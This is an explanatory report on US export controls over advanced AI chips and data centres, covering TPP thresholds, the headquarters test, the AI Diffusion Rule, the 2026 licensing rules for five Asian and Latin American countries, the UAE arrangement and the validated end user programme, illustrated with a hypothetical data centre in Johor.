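# Controlling where advanced AI computing power is used, through data-centre authorisations and cloud access rules

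## Chips, data centres, rented computing and export law

Governments control AI computing power through rules on where companies may put the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and who may operate or rent those chips. The United States has written the most elaborate set of rules, and since October 2022 their main aim has been to slow China's military use of AI. Most of the difficulty with these controls arises because customs officers can stop a chip at a border, but compute, the calculating work the chip does, can cross that border over an ordinary internet connection.

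### Why the chips sit together and the users do not

An advanced AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once, with fast memory beside it to supply the data. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip that engineers first built for video games. The standard example, the H100 from the American company Nvidia, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

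Even at that speed, one chip is far too slow to train a leading model. Suppose a training run takes 10^25 operations, a plausible figure for a large model, and the chip averages 40% of its peak speed. One H100 would need about 800 years. Ten thousand would need a month, provided they can share the work, which takes constant communication. Each chip uses its own portion of the training data to calculate how the model's weights (its internal numbers) should change, and the group has to combine those corrections before the next step can start. The largest models also don't fit in a single chip's memory, so even one calculation runs across several chips.

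Builders therefore pack thousands of chips close together and join them with very fast links. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), after the first US controls Nvidia made its first chips for the Chinese market by cutting the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for its language model.

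A data centre's users can be anywhere. A developer on another continent can upload code and data, start a training run from a laptop and download the finished weights, which fit on a few ordinary disks. Using a finished model requires even less data transfer, since a typical question and answer come to a few kilobytes of text.

### The parties behind one chip

In a hypothetical data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, a Malaysian property company owns the building and supplies power and cooling. A Japanese leasing company owns the servers, which hold 2,000 H100 chips. A Singaporean cloud provider leases the servers, runs them and sells time on them. Its largest customer is a software firm in Singapore that trains models to order. The software firm's largest client is an online retailer in Shenzhen, China.

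Five companies from four countries are involved with each chip, and the one that benefits most from the work is furthest from the hardware. The cloud provider's invoices list only a Singaporean firm, and the landlord may know little beyond the size of the electricity bill. A government that wants to keep the retailer away from these chips has to choose which of the other companies to regulate, and each has different information.

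What they know depends partly on what the customer rents:

- In colocation, the tenant brings its own machines and rents only space, power and cooling. If the cloud provider owned the servers in Johor, it would be a colocation tenant of the property company.
- A customer can rent whole machines. The provider still owns them, but the customer installs its own software and has each server to itself.
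- Renting through a cloud means taking a share of the provider's machines, often by the hour. The provider's software allots the capacity and meters it.
- A customer can also buy only a model's answers. It sends in questions and gets back text, while somebody else chooses the model and runs it. Most people who use AI use it this way.

For export law, the important distinction is between colocation and the other arrangements. A colocation tenant has to obtain chips, so the law can regulate their shipment. Customers in the other arrangements never receive the chips they use. Lawyers call this remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the underlying hardware, software or technology.

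### What US export law covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. The rules apply when an item is exported, re-exported or transferred within a country. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as if the Japanese leasing company moved its servers from Johor to Bangkok. A transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, even if the item does not move, such as if the company sold the servers to another firm in Johor. Any of the three may need an export licence, which is BIS's permission to send a given item to a given place or person, or for a given use.

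*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that even the newest export controls do not, by their terms, cover renting a chip in an American data centre to a Chinese company, because the chip has not been exported.

Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, but US law can still apply to those chips. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims jurisdiction over an item if it is of US origin, leaves from the United States, contains more than a set share of US content (generally 25%), or is the "direct product" of certain US technology or production equipment. The last ground matters most for chips made abroad. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), a foreign-made chip can be subject to US law because its designers used specified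 American software, or because an essential machine in the factory, including testing equipment, is a product of American technology. Leading chipmakers almost always meet at least one of these conditions. BIS has applied similar reasoning to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, warning in May 2025 that merely using its Ascend processors would break US rules. The direct product rule for advanced chips once covered only certain destinations and buyers, but it now applies worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026.

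### How BIS measures a chip

Whether a chip counts as advanced depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), a score that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) adopted in October 2023:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication plus one addition. Doubling the count turns it into ordinary operations, so TPP is simply trillions of operations a second times the number of bits. For the H100 that gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Using 8-bit numbers gives the same score, because the chip then runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. (Nvidia also advertises about 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes data with a convenient pattern of zeros, and BIS does not count it.)

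A data-centre chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into this category if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. BIS added the density test because buyers could otherwise get the same computing power by combining more, smaller chips.

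TPP can be added up across chips, which lets BIS set limits for whole data centres as well as for single chips. A thousand H100s, for example, have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. But TPP measures only peak arithmetic performance and leaves out memory speed, which matters a great deal when a model is answering questions. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had fewer processing cores than the H100 but kept fast memory, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as optimised for running models.

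### Knowledge, and the headquarters test

Some export rules, such as the requirement for a licence to send a chip to a certain country, apply regardless of what the exporter knew. Rules about who will use an item, and for what, usually apply only if the exporter has "knowledge", which has a broad legal meaning. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), explains that since 1996 it has included reason to know and awareness of a high probability. An exporter who notices a warning sign is expected to look into it before shipping. BIS's list of such signs includes being unable to find out where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

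Companies that export nothing can also be liable because of what they know. A provision called General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to finance, store, use, loan or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The Malaysian landlord and the Japanese leasing company could both break US law this way.

The knowledge standard matters most for a test that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in October 2023. Until then, the chip controls depended largely on where the chips were going, and a Chinese company could avoid them by opening a data centre in a country where chip exports needed no licence. BIS responded by requiring a licence for exports to almost any country when the exporter knows that the chips are going to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US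 arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A "restricted-country company" here means a firm that meets this test, wherever it is registered. For example, a German subsidiary of a Shenzhen company is a restricted-country company even if it is buying chips for a building in Frankfurt.

The retailer in the Johor example is one too, but the test, as most of the industry read it, did not stop it, because the chips went to a Japanese owner and a Singaporean operator and the retailer bought only the results. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that companies from the restricted countries did rent capacity in this way, including in Southeast Asia. Over the same period, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced US AI chips. The National Law Review attributes this mainly to data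 centres serving China, and probably in part to diversion (chips passed on to buyers who are not allowed to have them). That seems likely, though import figures alone cannot distinguish these two causes from each other or from ordinary local demand.

### Three meanings of "where"

"Where compute is used" can mean where the chips are, who uses them, or for what purpose. In Johor, Malaysia, these three things are largely unrelated.

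| Meaning | In the Johor data centre | Controls that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips stand | Malaysia | Licences by destination country; advance approval of data centres |
| Who uses them | A Singaporean software firm, for a retailer in Shenzhen | The headquarters test; providers' checks on customers; the remote access rule of November 2026 |
| For what | Recommending products to shoppers | Bans on uses such as military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction |

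Advance approval belongs partly in the second row as well, since BIS approves an operator along with its site.

The US government says its concern is purpose. In 2023 BIS justified its chip controls by citing automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic missiles and cyber attacks. But purpose is the hardest of the three to observe, because the same chips running much the same software can train a shopping recommender or a target recogniser. So BIS mostly regulates location and nationality as stand-ins for purpose, which can restrict harmless uses and miss military ones. A licence requirement for Malaysia delays a hospital in Kuala Lumpur with no connection to China, and the headquarters test would miss a Singaporean firm that secretly worked for a foreign army, unless the exporter had reason to suspect it.

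### US policy from October 2022 to November 2026

Policy has not moved steadily in one direction. The Congressional Research Service's chronology, which runs to September 2025, and later official notices give this sequence:

- October 2022: BIS requires licences to send advanced AI chips to China.
- October 2023: BIS adopts TPP, adds the headquarters test and extends licensing to many more countries.
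- October 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) lets data centres abroad apply for approval in advance, as "validated end users".
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to the China controls.
- January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sets out worldwide licensing with limits by country.
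- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approves sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and a rival chip from AMD, with 15% of the proceeds to go to the US government.
- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces presumed refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 going to China.
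- January 2026: the House of Representatives passes the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to put remote access under export control law.
- November 2026: BIS's remote access rule, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) dates to the 19th, takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

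## Licensing chips by destination country

The United States can require a licence for the advanced AI chips that would go into a data centre in Malaysia, and then refuse to grant one. It can't refuse planning permission, so the developer can still build the data centre and connect it to the grid, but without the chips the site can't provide advanced AI computing power. US export law also covers these chips when they are ordered from Taiwan.

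To run a licence like this, BIS needs little information beyond where the chips are going, which the exporter must state anyway. Finding out who will use them means looking inside the data centre. The control's effect depends on which destinations require a licence and how BIS decides the applications. In January 2025 BIS required licences for every country and set numerical limits for most of them. In November 2026 it required licences for a much shorter list of countries and set no country limits.

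### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office. The White House (2025) argued that the United States should not "offshore" the technology but should ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". BIS planned to do both by letting small quantities of chips go almost anywhere while keeping the largest clusters in countries where it thought theft and diversion were least likely.

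BIS began with a licence requirement for every destination and then relaxed it to different degrees for three groups:

- **Eighteen partners:** Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies located and headquartered there could generally receive chips without a licence, once they had certified that they would follow certain conditions.
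- **Arms-embargoed countries and Macau:** BIS kept its presumption of refusal. As Mayer Brown (2025) explained, the presumption followed these countries' companies to any other country.
- **Everyone else:** BIS presumed approval until the chips licensed for a country reached a default limit of 790 million TPP, and refusal after that.

To be listed as a partner, a country needed measures against diversion and an AI industry that BIS expected to serve interests shared with the United States. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members made the list. Poland, Portugal and Austria were in the same group as India and Brazil.

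Dividing a limit by the H100's score of about 15,800 TPP converts it into a number of chips. The default limit of 790,000,000 TPP allows about 50,000 H100s, the figure Digital Policy Alert also gives. The last column below shows how long the chips would take to perform 10^26 operations as one cluster running at 40% of peak speed. In the same rule, BIS used 10^26 training operations to identify the most advanced models, whose unpublished weights it also wanted to control.

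| Provision | TPP | H100s | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default limit for a country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | About 50,000 | 2 months |
| The same limit, doubled | 1,580 million | About 100,000 | 1 month |
| Small orders, per owner per year | 26.9 million | About 1,700 | Nearly 5 years |

BIS said that the default limit would let countries develop any model "short of the frontier". By the standards of January 2025, the limit allowed slightly more than that, since one owner with a country's whole allowance in one place could have crossed the 10^26 mark in two months. But BIS expected the frontier to advance so far that by 2027 even clusters a generation behind it would need about 320,000 H100s.

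The 790 million was a total for all three years, but the Bureau of Industry and Security also wrote that it would add up the chips licensed "in a given calendar year", so it is not entirely clear how the count would have worked. Applicants had to attach a real purchase order, and licences generally lasted one year. Both conditions would have made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's allowance without buying anything.

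A government could as much as double its limit by giving the United States security commitments about the chips. BIS also offered separate allowances to companies it approved in advance. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips sent to these companies would not have counted against the host country's limit.

#### The exception for small orders

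An owner outside the restricted countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, provided it wasn't a restricted-country company. The seller had to ship directly to the owner rather than through a distributor, obtain a certificate that the owner was still under the limit, and notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

The 2,000 H100s in the Johor data centre would have slightly exceeded the exception's limit if they had all arrived in one year. But the limit reset each January, so the Japanese owner could have received 1,000 in December and another 1,000 a month later.

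The gap was larger across a whole country, because BIS planned to count only licensed chips towards the country's limit, and small orders needed no licence. Thirty unrelated companies, each ordering the maximum allowed without a licence, could have imported about 51,000 H100s in a single year, slightly more than the country's default limit for all three years. The chips would have been in thirty separate clusters, each too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time. That is acceptable if the concern is a single very large training run, but it could make diversion to China harder to detect, since thirty small owners are probably harder to monitor than one large one.

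BIS gave up enforcing the limits two days before exporters had to start complying on 15 May 2025, so there is no evidence on whether the limits would have worked. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and US allies.

### Five countries and an exemption for American buyers

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. WilmerHale point out that the requirement depends on the destination and applies whatever the chips are for. It also covers transfers within each country.

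BIS's stated reason is that all five countries present a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The choice of Malaysia and Thailand was no surprise, since Mondaq's *Post-Recission* described reports in July 2025 that the administration was already drafting controls on both after a surge in chip shipments. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* rates Singapore's position as much stronger than that of Thailand, where press reports have connected a Bangkok firm to alleged diversion schemes. The same risk label therefore covers quite different problems, because a country with good export controls can still be a risky destination if enough chips and trading companies pass through it.

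BIS decides applications case by case. It considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the destination country's export controls work, and how far its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. BIS has published no limit for any of the five, and it has abolished the exception for small orders. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Thai university could have imported up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, but it will now generally need one even for its first server.

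The main exemption is for American companies. No licence is needed if the final recipient or end user has its headquarters in the United States, or has a US ultimate parent, provided the supplier reports the shipment to BIS. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the deadline as the first business day of the following month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what each report must contain:

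- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product, its export classification and its TPP
- the quantity and the date.

In Johor, then, the Japanese leasing company would need a licence for 2,000 more H100s, while an American cloud provider could import 20,000 without one. The requirement therefore favours American ownership of computing power in Malaysia more than it limits the amount. This has some security logic, because an American parent has a great deal to lose from breaking US law, and the reports give BIS a running record of what its subsidiaries receive. US ownership doesn't determine who rents the servers, but BIS has a separate control on serving companies from restricted countries, and American operators are not exempt from it.

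The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that Commerce will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports from their countries. Those restrictions could affect exporters who have nothing to do with chips or data centres.

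### The rest of the map

Law firms describe the November rule's effect on other countries differently. Morrison Foerster write that it "restores" licence requirements for three of BIS's country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5, while Holland & Knight call the requirement for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) new. Both descriptions match the wording of the regulations more closely than they match what exporters had to do.

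The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations after May 2025, but BIS enforced only part of it. According to a July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS applied the headquarters test everywhere but otherwise enforced licences only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. These were essentially the destinations it had controlled since October 2023. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) also noted that licence requirements for most of the Middle East had never gone away. In November 2026 BIS amended the regulations to match what it was enforcing. The licence requirement for exports to Saudi Arabia remained in force throughout.

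The UAE had been in group D:4, so its licence requirement also dated from 2023. In July 2026 BIS moved the country to A:5, which on its own would have ended the requirement, but BIS added a special provision to keep the requirement for everyone except approved recipients. A&O Shearman connect the UAE's place in the November rule to this earlier provision, and the July text supports them, so the requirement was not new.

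The table below shows the licensing position since November 2026. The examples in its second row come from Mondaq's list of countries that BIS controlled in October 2023.

| Destination | Does the destination require a licence? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and arms-embargoed countries | Yes | Presumed refusal, with case-by-case review of some less powerful chips for China and Macau |
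| Other countries in groups D:1 and D:4, such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar | Yes | Presumed approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless BIS has approved the recipient and all end users | Presumed approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient is American | Case by case |
| Elsewhere, such as Germany, India and Poland | No | Not applicable |

India and Poland would have had limits under the AI Diffusion Rule but now have none. Singapore faces a less favourable standard of review than Saudi Arabia. That is hard to explain by the quality of their export controls alone, but makes more sense if BIS is mainly reacting to where Chinese companies have been finding computing power.

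### The bargain with the United Arab Emirates

The Emirati arrangement goes furthest in replacing a country rule with a list of names. It grew out of an AI cooperation framework that the two governments agreed in May 2025. Under the July 2026 rule, three sorts of recipient can import advanced AI chips into the UAE without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
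- the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

The final recipient and every end user must be approved, which is stricter than the rule for the five new countries, where an American recipient is enough. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide. BIS intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, another Emirati company. The bans on dangerous uses and users still apply after approval.

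G42 and Core42 are on the list only temporarily. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) gives the period as 270 days, and the rule sets the end date as 6 April 2027. By then the two must either have become US companies or have applied to BIS to stay on the list. Becoming a US company is an unusual condition for an export rule, and it has the same rationale as the exemption for American buyers in Malaysia.

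Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) explains that the approvals depend on the UAE's renewed commitment to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. BIS also gave security reasons, citing the military partnership, the UAE's own export controls and the BIS officer stationed there. Unlike the investment, which is best understood as the price of access, these reasons bear on whether chips will leak out of the country.

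The July rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved recipient may import. BIS expects the whole package, which also covers military and other goods, to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year. A single application can cover thousands of chips, so that figure gives little idea of the computing power involved.

BIS did not make this bargain a general condition in November 2026. The factors it has listed for reviewing applications from the five countries do not include investment in the United States. It also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's country groups, along with the offer to double a country's limit in return for government commitments. A government such as Malaysia's or Brazil's can still improve its companies' chances by tightening export controls and working with BIS, but there is no longer a published number of chips to gain by doing so.

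### Arrival and use

All of these schemes control where chips are sent rather than how they are used. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* recounts reports of a Chinese company whose engineers carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, trained AI models on American chips in data centres there, and planned to take the results back to China. This did not require smuggling any chips. A limit on Malaysia's imports would have reduced the computing power available in the country, but would not have determined who could use it. If the Chinese company was willing to pay more than local customers, a tighter limit might have hurt the local customers first.

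BIS was aware of the problem when it wrote the AI Diffusion Rule. Chip owners in the eighteen partner countries had to certify that they would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. This requirement restricted how chips were used, even in the countries BIS trusted most. BIS deliberately left people everywhere free to use finished models over the internet.

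Chips are also harder to count once they have arrived. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a chip stopped counting towards a country's limit if its owner lost it, resold it or moved it elsewhere. This makes sense for measuring what a country has installed, but a chip smuggled to China and recorded as lost would have made room for a replacement. Enforcing the limit therefore required someone to check the reported losses.

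The default limit also didn't vary by country size. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same limit as Malta, with about half a million. Within a country, a hospital and a shell company drew on the same allowance. BIS softened this by presuming approval for companies with headquarters in partner countries, so the restriction fell mostly on local firms.

A hard limit still has the advantage of bounding the worst case. If BIS misjudged every buyer in a country and a hostile government gained control of all the chips licensed there, the loss would be about 50,000 H100s. Checks on individual customers can't give that assurance, because a single failure could involve a very large cluster. The small-order exception and the separate allowances for approved companies had already weakened the limit, and the 2026 rules set no limit for Malaysia or the UAE, so BIS depends on judging each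 recipient there correctly.

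## Approving companies in advance to build data centres abroad

BIS can vet a data-centre operator once and then let any supplier ship chips to it for as long as it keeps to a set of conditions. BIS calls a company with this status a validated end user (VEU). Without this status, an operator that adds servers every few months would have to keep applying for export licences, and BIS would have to judge the same company each time.

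BIS has approved companies in China and India in this way since 2007. The approved sites included Boeing's composites plant in Tianjin and, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*, the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix. In October 2024 BIS opened a second branch of the programme for data centres, and made it harder to join than the first.

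### How the October 2024 programme worked

The new branch covered any country where advanced AI chips needed a licence, apart from those under a US arms embargo. In 2024 that included Saudi Arabia and the UAE but not Malaysia, where most buyers didn't need BIS's permission in the first place. An operator could apply for itself, or a company that wanted to sell to it could apply on its behalf. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for:

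- the data centre's current and potential customers, unless a law prevented the operator from naming them
- any dealings with organisations on US sanctions and export blacklists
- the rules for entering the building and logging in to the machines
- a cybersecurity plan, including how the operator would log and monitor activity
- the amount of computing power that each intended use required
- the design of the network, and how the operator would keep prohibited technology and vendors out of its supply chain.

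The estimate of computing power for each use was probably valuable because officials could later compare it with the data centre's actual use. The host country's government also had to assure the United States that the operator would use the chips safely and securely.

Officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then decided the application together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* gave them 30 days after every agency had the complete file, not counting time spent waiting for more information. Approval required a unanimous vote, so one department could block a company, though another department could appeal to a more senior committee. Removing an approved company required only a majority. A company that was not approved could still apply for ordinary licences.

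A successful applicant received a letter that listed what it could import and on what conditions. BIS planned to base the conditions on the risk. For example, it might bar staff who worked for certain countries, or limit how much computing power the operator could sell to those countries. The chips had to stay at sites BIS had approved. An operator could move them between its own approved sites in the same country, but needed separate permission to send them abroad.

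Every six months, operators had to report which chips they held, when the chips had arrived, how they were using them, who their customers were and what each customer was doing. If the Johor data centre had been in the programme, its operator would have had to name the software firm that trains models to order, but not necessarily the retailer in Shenzhen behind it. Operators also had to tell BIS promptly about any material change and let US officials review their records on site. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an approval, in whole or in part.

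However, if a chip stopped needing a licence for the country where the data centre was located, the operator no longer had to follow the conditions attached to that chip. BIS could therefore lose control over an approved data centre by relaxing the licence requirement for its host country.

BIS expected only about ten applications, which suggests that it had a few very large projects in mind.

### Universal and national approval

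The AI Diffusion Rule required licences everywhere, which made advance approval useful in almost every country. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Harithas (2025) called the rule perhaps the most ambitious exercise of "technological statecraft" in modern history, because it governed where chips could go and how their owners had to secure them, as well as who could buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the limits on each country, which were tight by default, were partly intended to encourage companies to qualify for approval.

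BIS offered two kinds of approval, depending on where a company had its headquarters. Companies from the United States and the eighteen partner countries could apply for universal approval, which let them build in any country except Macau and those under an arms embargo. Companies with this approval did not need a new one for each site, but had to tell BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data centre, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

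Companies from elsewhere, such as India, Poland or the UAE, could apply only for national approval, one country at a time. Their own government also needed an arrangement with the United States. National approval limited how much computing power each company could have in each country. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) puts this limit at 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising each quarter to just over 5 billion by 2027. That is an increase from about 40,000 H100s to 320,000. By 2027, one approved company in India could therefore have held more than six times as many chips as the default limit allowed all unapproved companies there combined.

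The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that 320,000 H100s would have kept a nationally approved company about one generation behind the leaders in hardware. But BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* barred approved companies from training the most advanced closed models outside the partner countries without permission. They could adapt an existing model of that kind if this took no more than 25% of the computing work of the original training.

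The Japanese owner of the Johor data centre could have sought universal approval, but the Singaporean operator could not, because Singapore was not a partner. Hogan Lovells note that where one company owned the chips and another ran them, the operator needed universal approval too. The Japanese company would therefore have had to run the servers itself or hire an operator from a partner country. Alternatively, the Singaporean company could have bought its own chips and applied for national approval in Malaysia, if its government had reached an arrangement with the United States.

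### A million chips under the share limits

BIS limited the share of total computing power that a company with universal approval could put in different places, but set no fixed ceiling on the amount. The total was the combined TPP of all the advanced AI chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, so a company could not avoid the limits by spreading its chips among affiliates.

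A holder could put no more than 25% of its total computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. BIS would have measured these shares on 1 February and 1 August each year.

For a company with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, the limits come to:

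| Location | American company | Company from another partner, such as Japan |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 500,000 | No minimum |
| United States and partners together | At least 750,000 | At least 750,000 |
| All other countries together | At most 250,000 | At most 250,000 |
| Any one other country | At most 70,000 | At most 70,000 |

Three countries at the 7% limit would hold only 210,000 chips, so a company would have needed at least four to use its full 250,000. An American company could, for instance, have kept 500,000 at home, split 250,000 between Germany and Japan, and sent 70,000 each to Malaysia, India and Brazil and the last 40,000 to Poland. The Japanese company did not have to keep any chips in Japan and could have put all of them in the United States.

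These limits stopped any one company from moving most of its computing power to the Gulf or South-East Asia, but they did not cap the total a country could receive. A single company could have sent 70,000 to Malaysia, already more than the country's default limit of about 50,000. Five companies of the same size could have sent 350,000.

A percentage limit also allows small companies far fewer chips than large ones. Under the 7% limit, a Dutch cloud provider with 10,000 H100s could have put only 700 in Brazil. Without approval, it could have bought about 1,700 for Brazil every year under the exception for small orders. For any company with fewer than about 24,000 H100s, the 7% limit would have allowed fewer chips in a country like Brazil than the exception allowed in one year. Universal approval would have been nearly useless to a small company whose business was mainly outside the partner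 countries.

### What an approved data centre had to do

The building had to meet parts of a Defense Department construction standard. BIS allowed no windows around the servers, and required either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The operator needed equipment and software to detect tampering, and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, a requirement presumably aimed at host governments.

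BIS based its computer security requirements on FedRAMP High, the standard that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and added further controls. An outside assessor that had already certified a cloud provider at that level had to certify compliance every year. Operators in Warsaw or Bangalore therefore probably had few firms to choose from, most of them American.

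The rules were strictest for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The operator had to keep these on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through every connection to them. If the normal rate would let someone extract the whole model within six months, only a narrow and closely reviewed interface could give access. For a model whose weights fill one terabyte, that rate is about 63 kilobytes a second, slower than most home internet connections, so an ordinary file-transfer link to the weights would not have been allowed.

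BIS judged staff by their work history rather than their nationality. Nobody who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country could enter the data centre unescorted. People who had worked for private companies from those countries needed extra vetting. Operators also needed a programme to detect employees who might misuse their access.

Under the supply-chain conditions, the operator and the chip supplier had to record who held the chips at each stage of delivery, inspect them on arrival, and report any theft or loss within 30 days. The operator also had to stop depending on advanced AI chips and advanced networking equipment from companies in China and the other embargoed countries. Hughes Hubbard & Reed concluded that BIS had designed the system to make operators choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

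Some conditions applied to the whole company, including its parents and subsidiaries. An applicant had to follow US restrictions on outbound investment as if it were American, and have no ties to military end users. Hughes Hubbard & Reed note that the second condition was not limited to the armed forces of embargoed countries. Read literally, it could have disqualified a Polish cloud provider for doing joint research with the Polish army, which seems to conflict with the aim of strengthening allies. BIS might well have been more lenient in practice.

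### What replaced the programme

It is unclear whether BIS ever approved a data centre under either version. The October 2024 programme ran for just over three months before BIS split it. The physical, cyber and personnel conditions were not due to take effect until 15 January 2026, eight months after BIS gave up the AI Diffusion Rule. Without that rule's worldwide licence requirement, an operator in India or Poland generally had no reason to seek approval.

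Operators in the Gulf still had a reason to join the programme, and Emirati data centres had been eligible since 2024. Yet when BIS settled its terms for the UAE in July 2026, it created a new list of approved companies instead of using the programme. This suggests that the programme had fallen out of use by then, though it doesn't prove that nobody had joined. Holland & Knight confirms that BIS removed the programme in November 2026 along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

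Two arrangements now serve part of the purpose of the advance-approval programme: the Emirati list, and the exemption for American buyers in the five countries that have needed licences since November 2026.

| | Universal or national approval (2025) | Emirati list (2026) | American exemption in five countries (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Four departments, unanimously | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting two other officials | Nobody, as it applies automatically |
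| What a company has to show | That it meets published security conditions | That approval suits US security and foreign policy interests | That it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
| Limit on chips | Share of the company's total, or a fixed amount per country | None published | None |

The Emirati list resembles the old programme most closely, but the July 2026 rule in the Federal Register contains nothing like the old security conditions. BIS says only that it will consider each case, including the applicant's ability to comply and its record. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process "undefined" and predicts that some private Emirati companies will see limited benefit from the rule for now. BIS also left the addresses of G42 and Core42 blank, whereas the old programme approved particular data centres. BIS may have set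 stricter terms in private, but other companies could not use those to prepare an application.

In the five other countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't vet American buyers beforehand. The reports required under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cover what has been shipped but not how well the data centre is guarded.

### Leverage over approved companies, and who could qualify

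The best argument for advance approval is that it lets the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforce conditions on a data centre after it is built. An ordinary export licence can carry conditions too, but it concerns particular shipments. An approved operator has obligations covering the whole data centre for as long as it wants to keep its status, and BIS can tighten them as it learns more.

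BIS's main threat is to cut off new chips. This matters a lot to a cloud company that has to keep buying them to stay competitive, but much less to an operator content with what it has, because revoking approval doesn't switch off the chips already installed. The threat would have been strongest against companies with universal approval, since BIS could have revoked that approval worldwide. An American company with a badly run site in Brazil would also have risked its projects in India and Malaysia.

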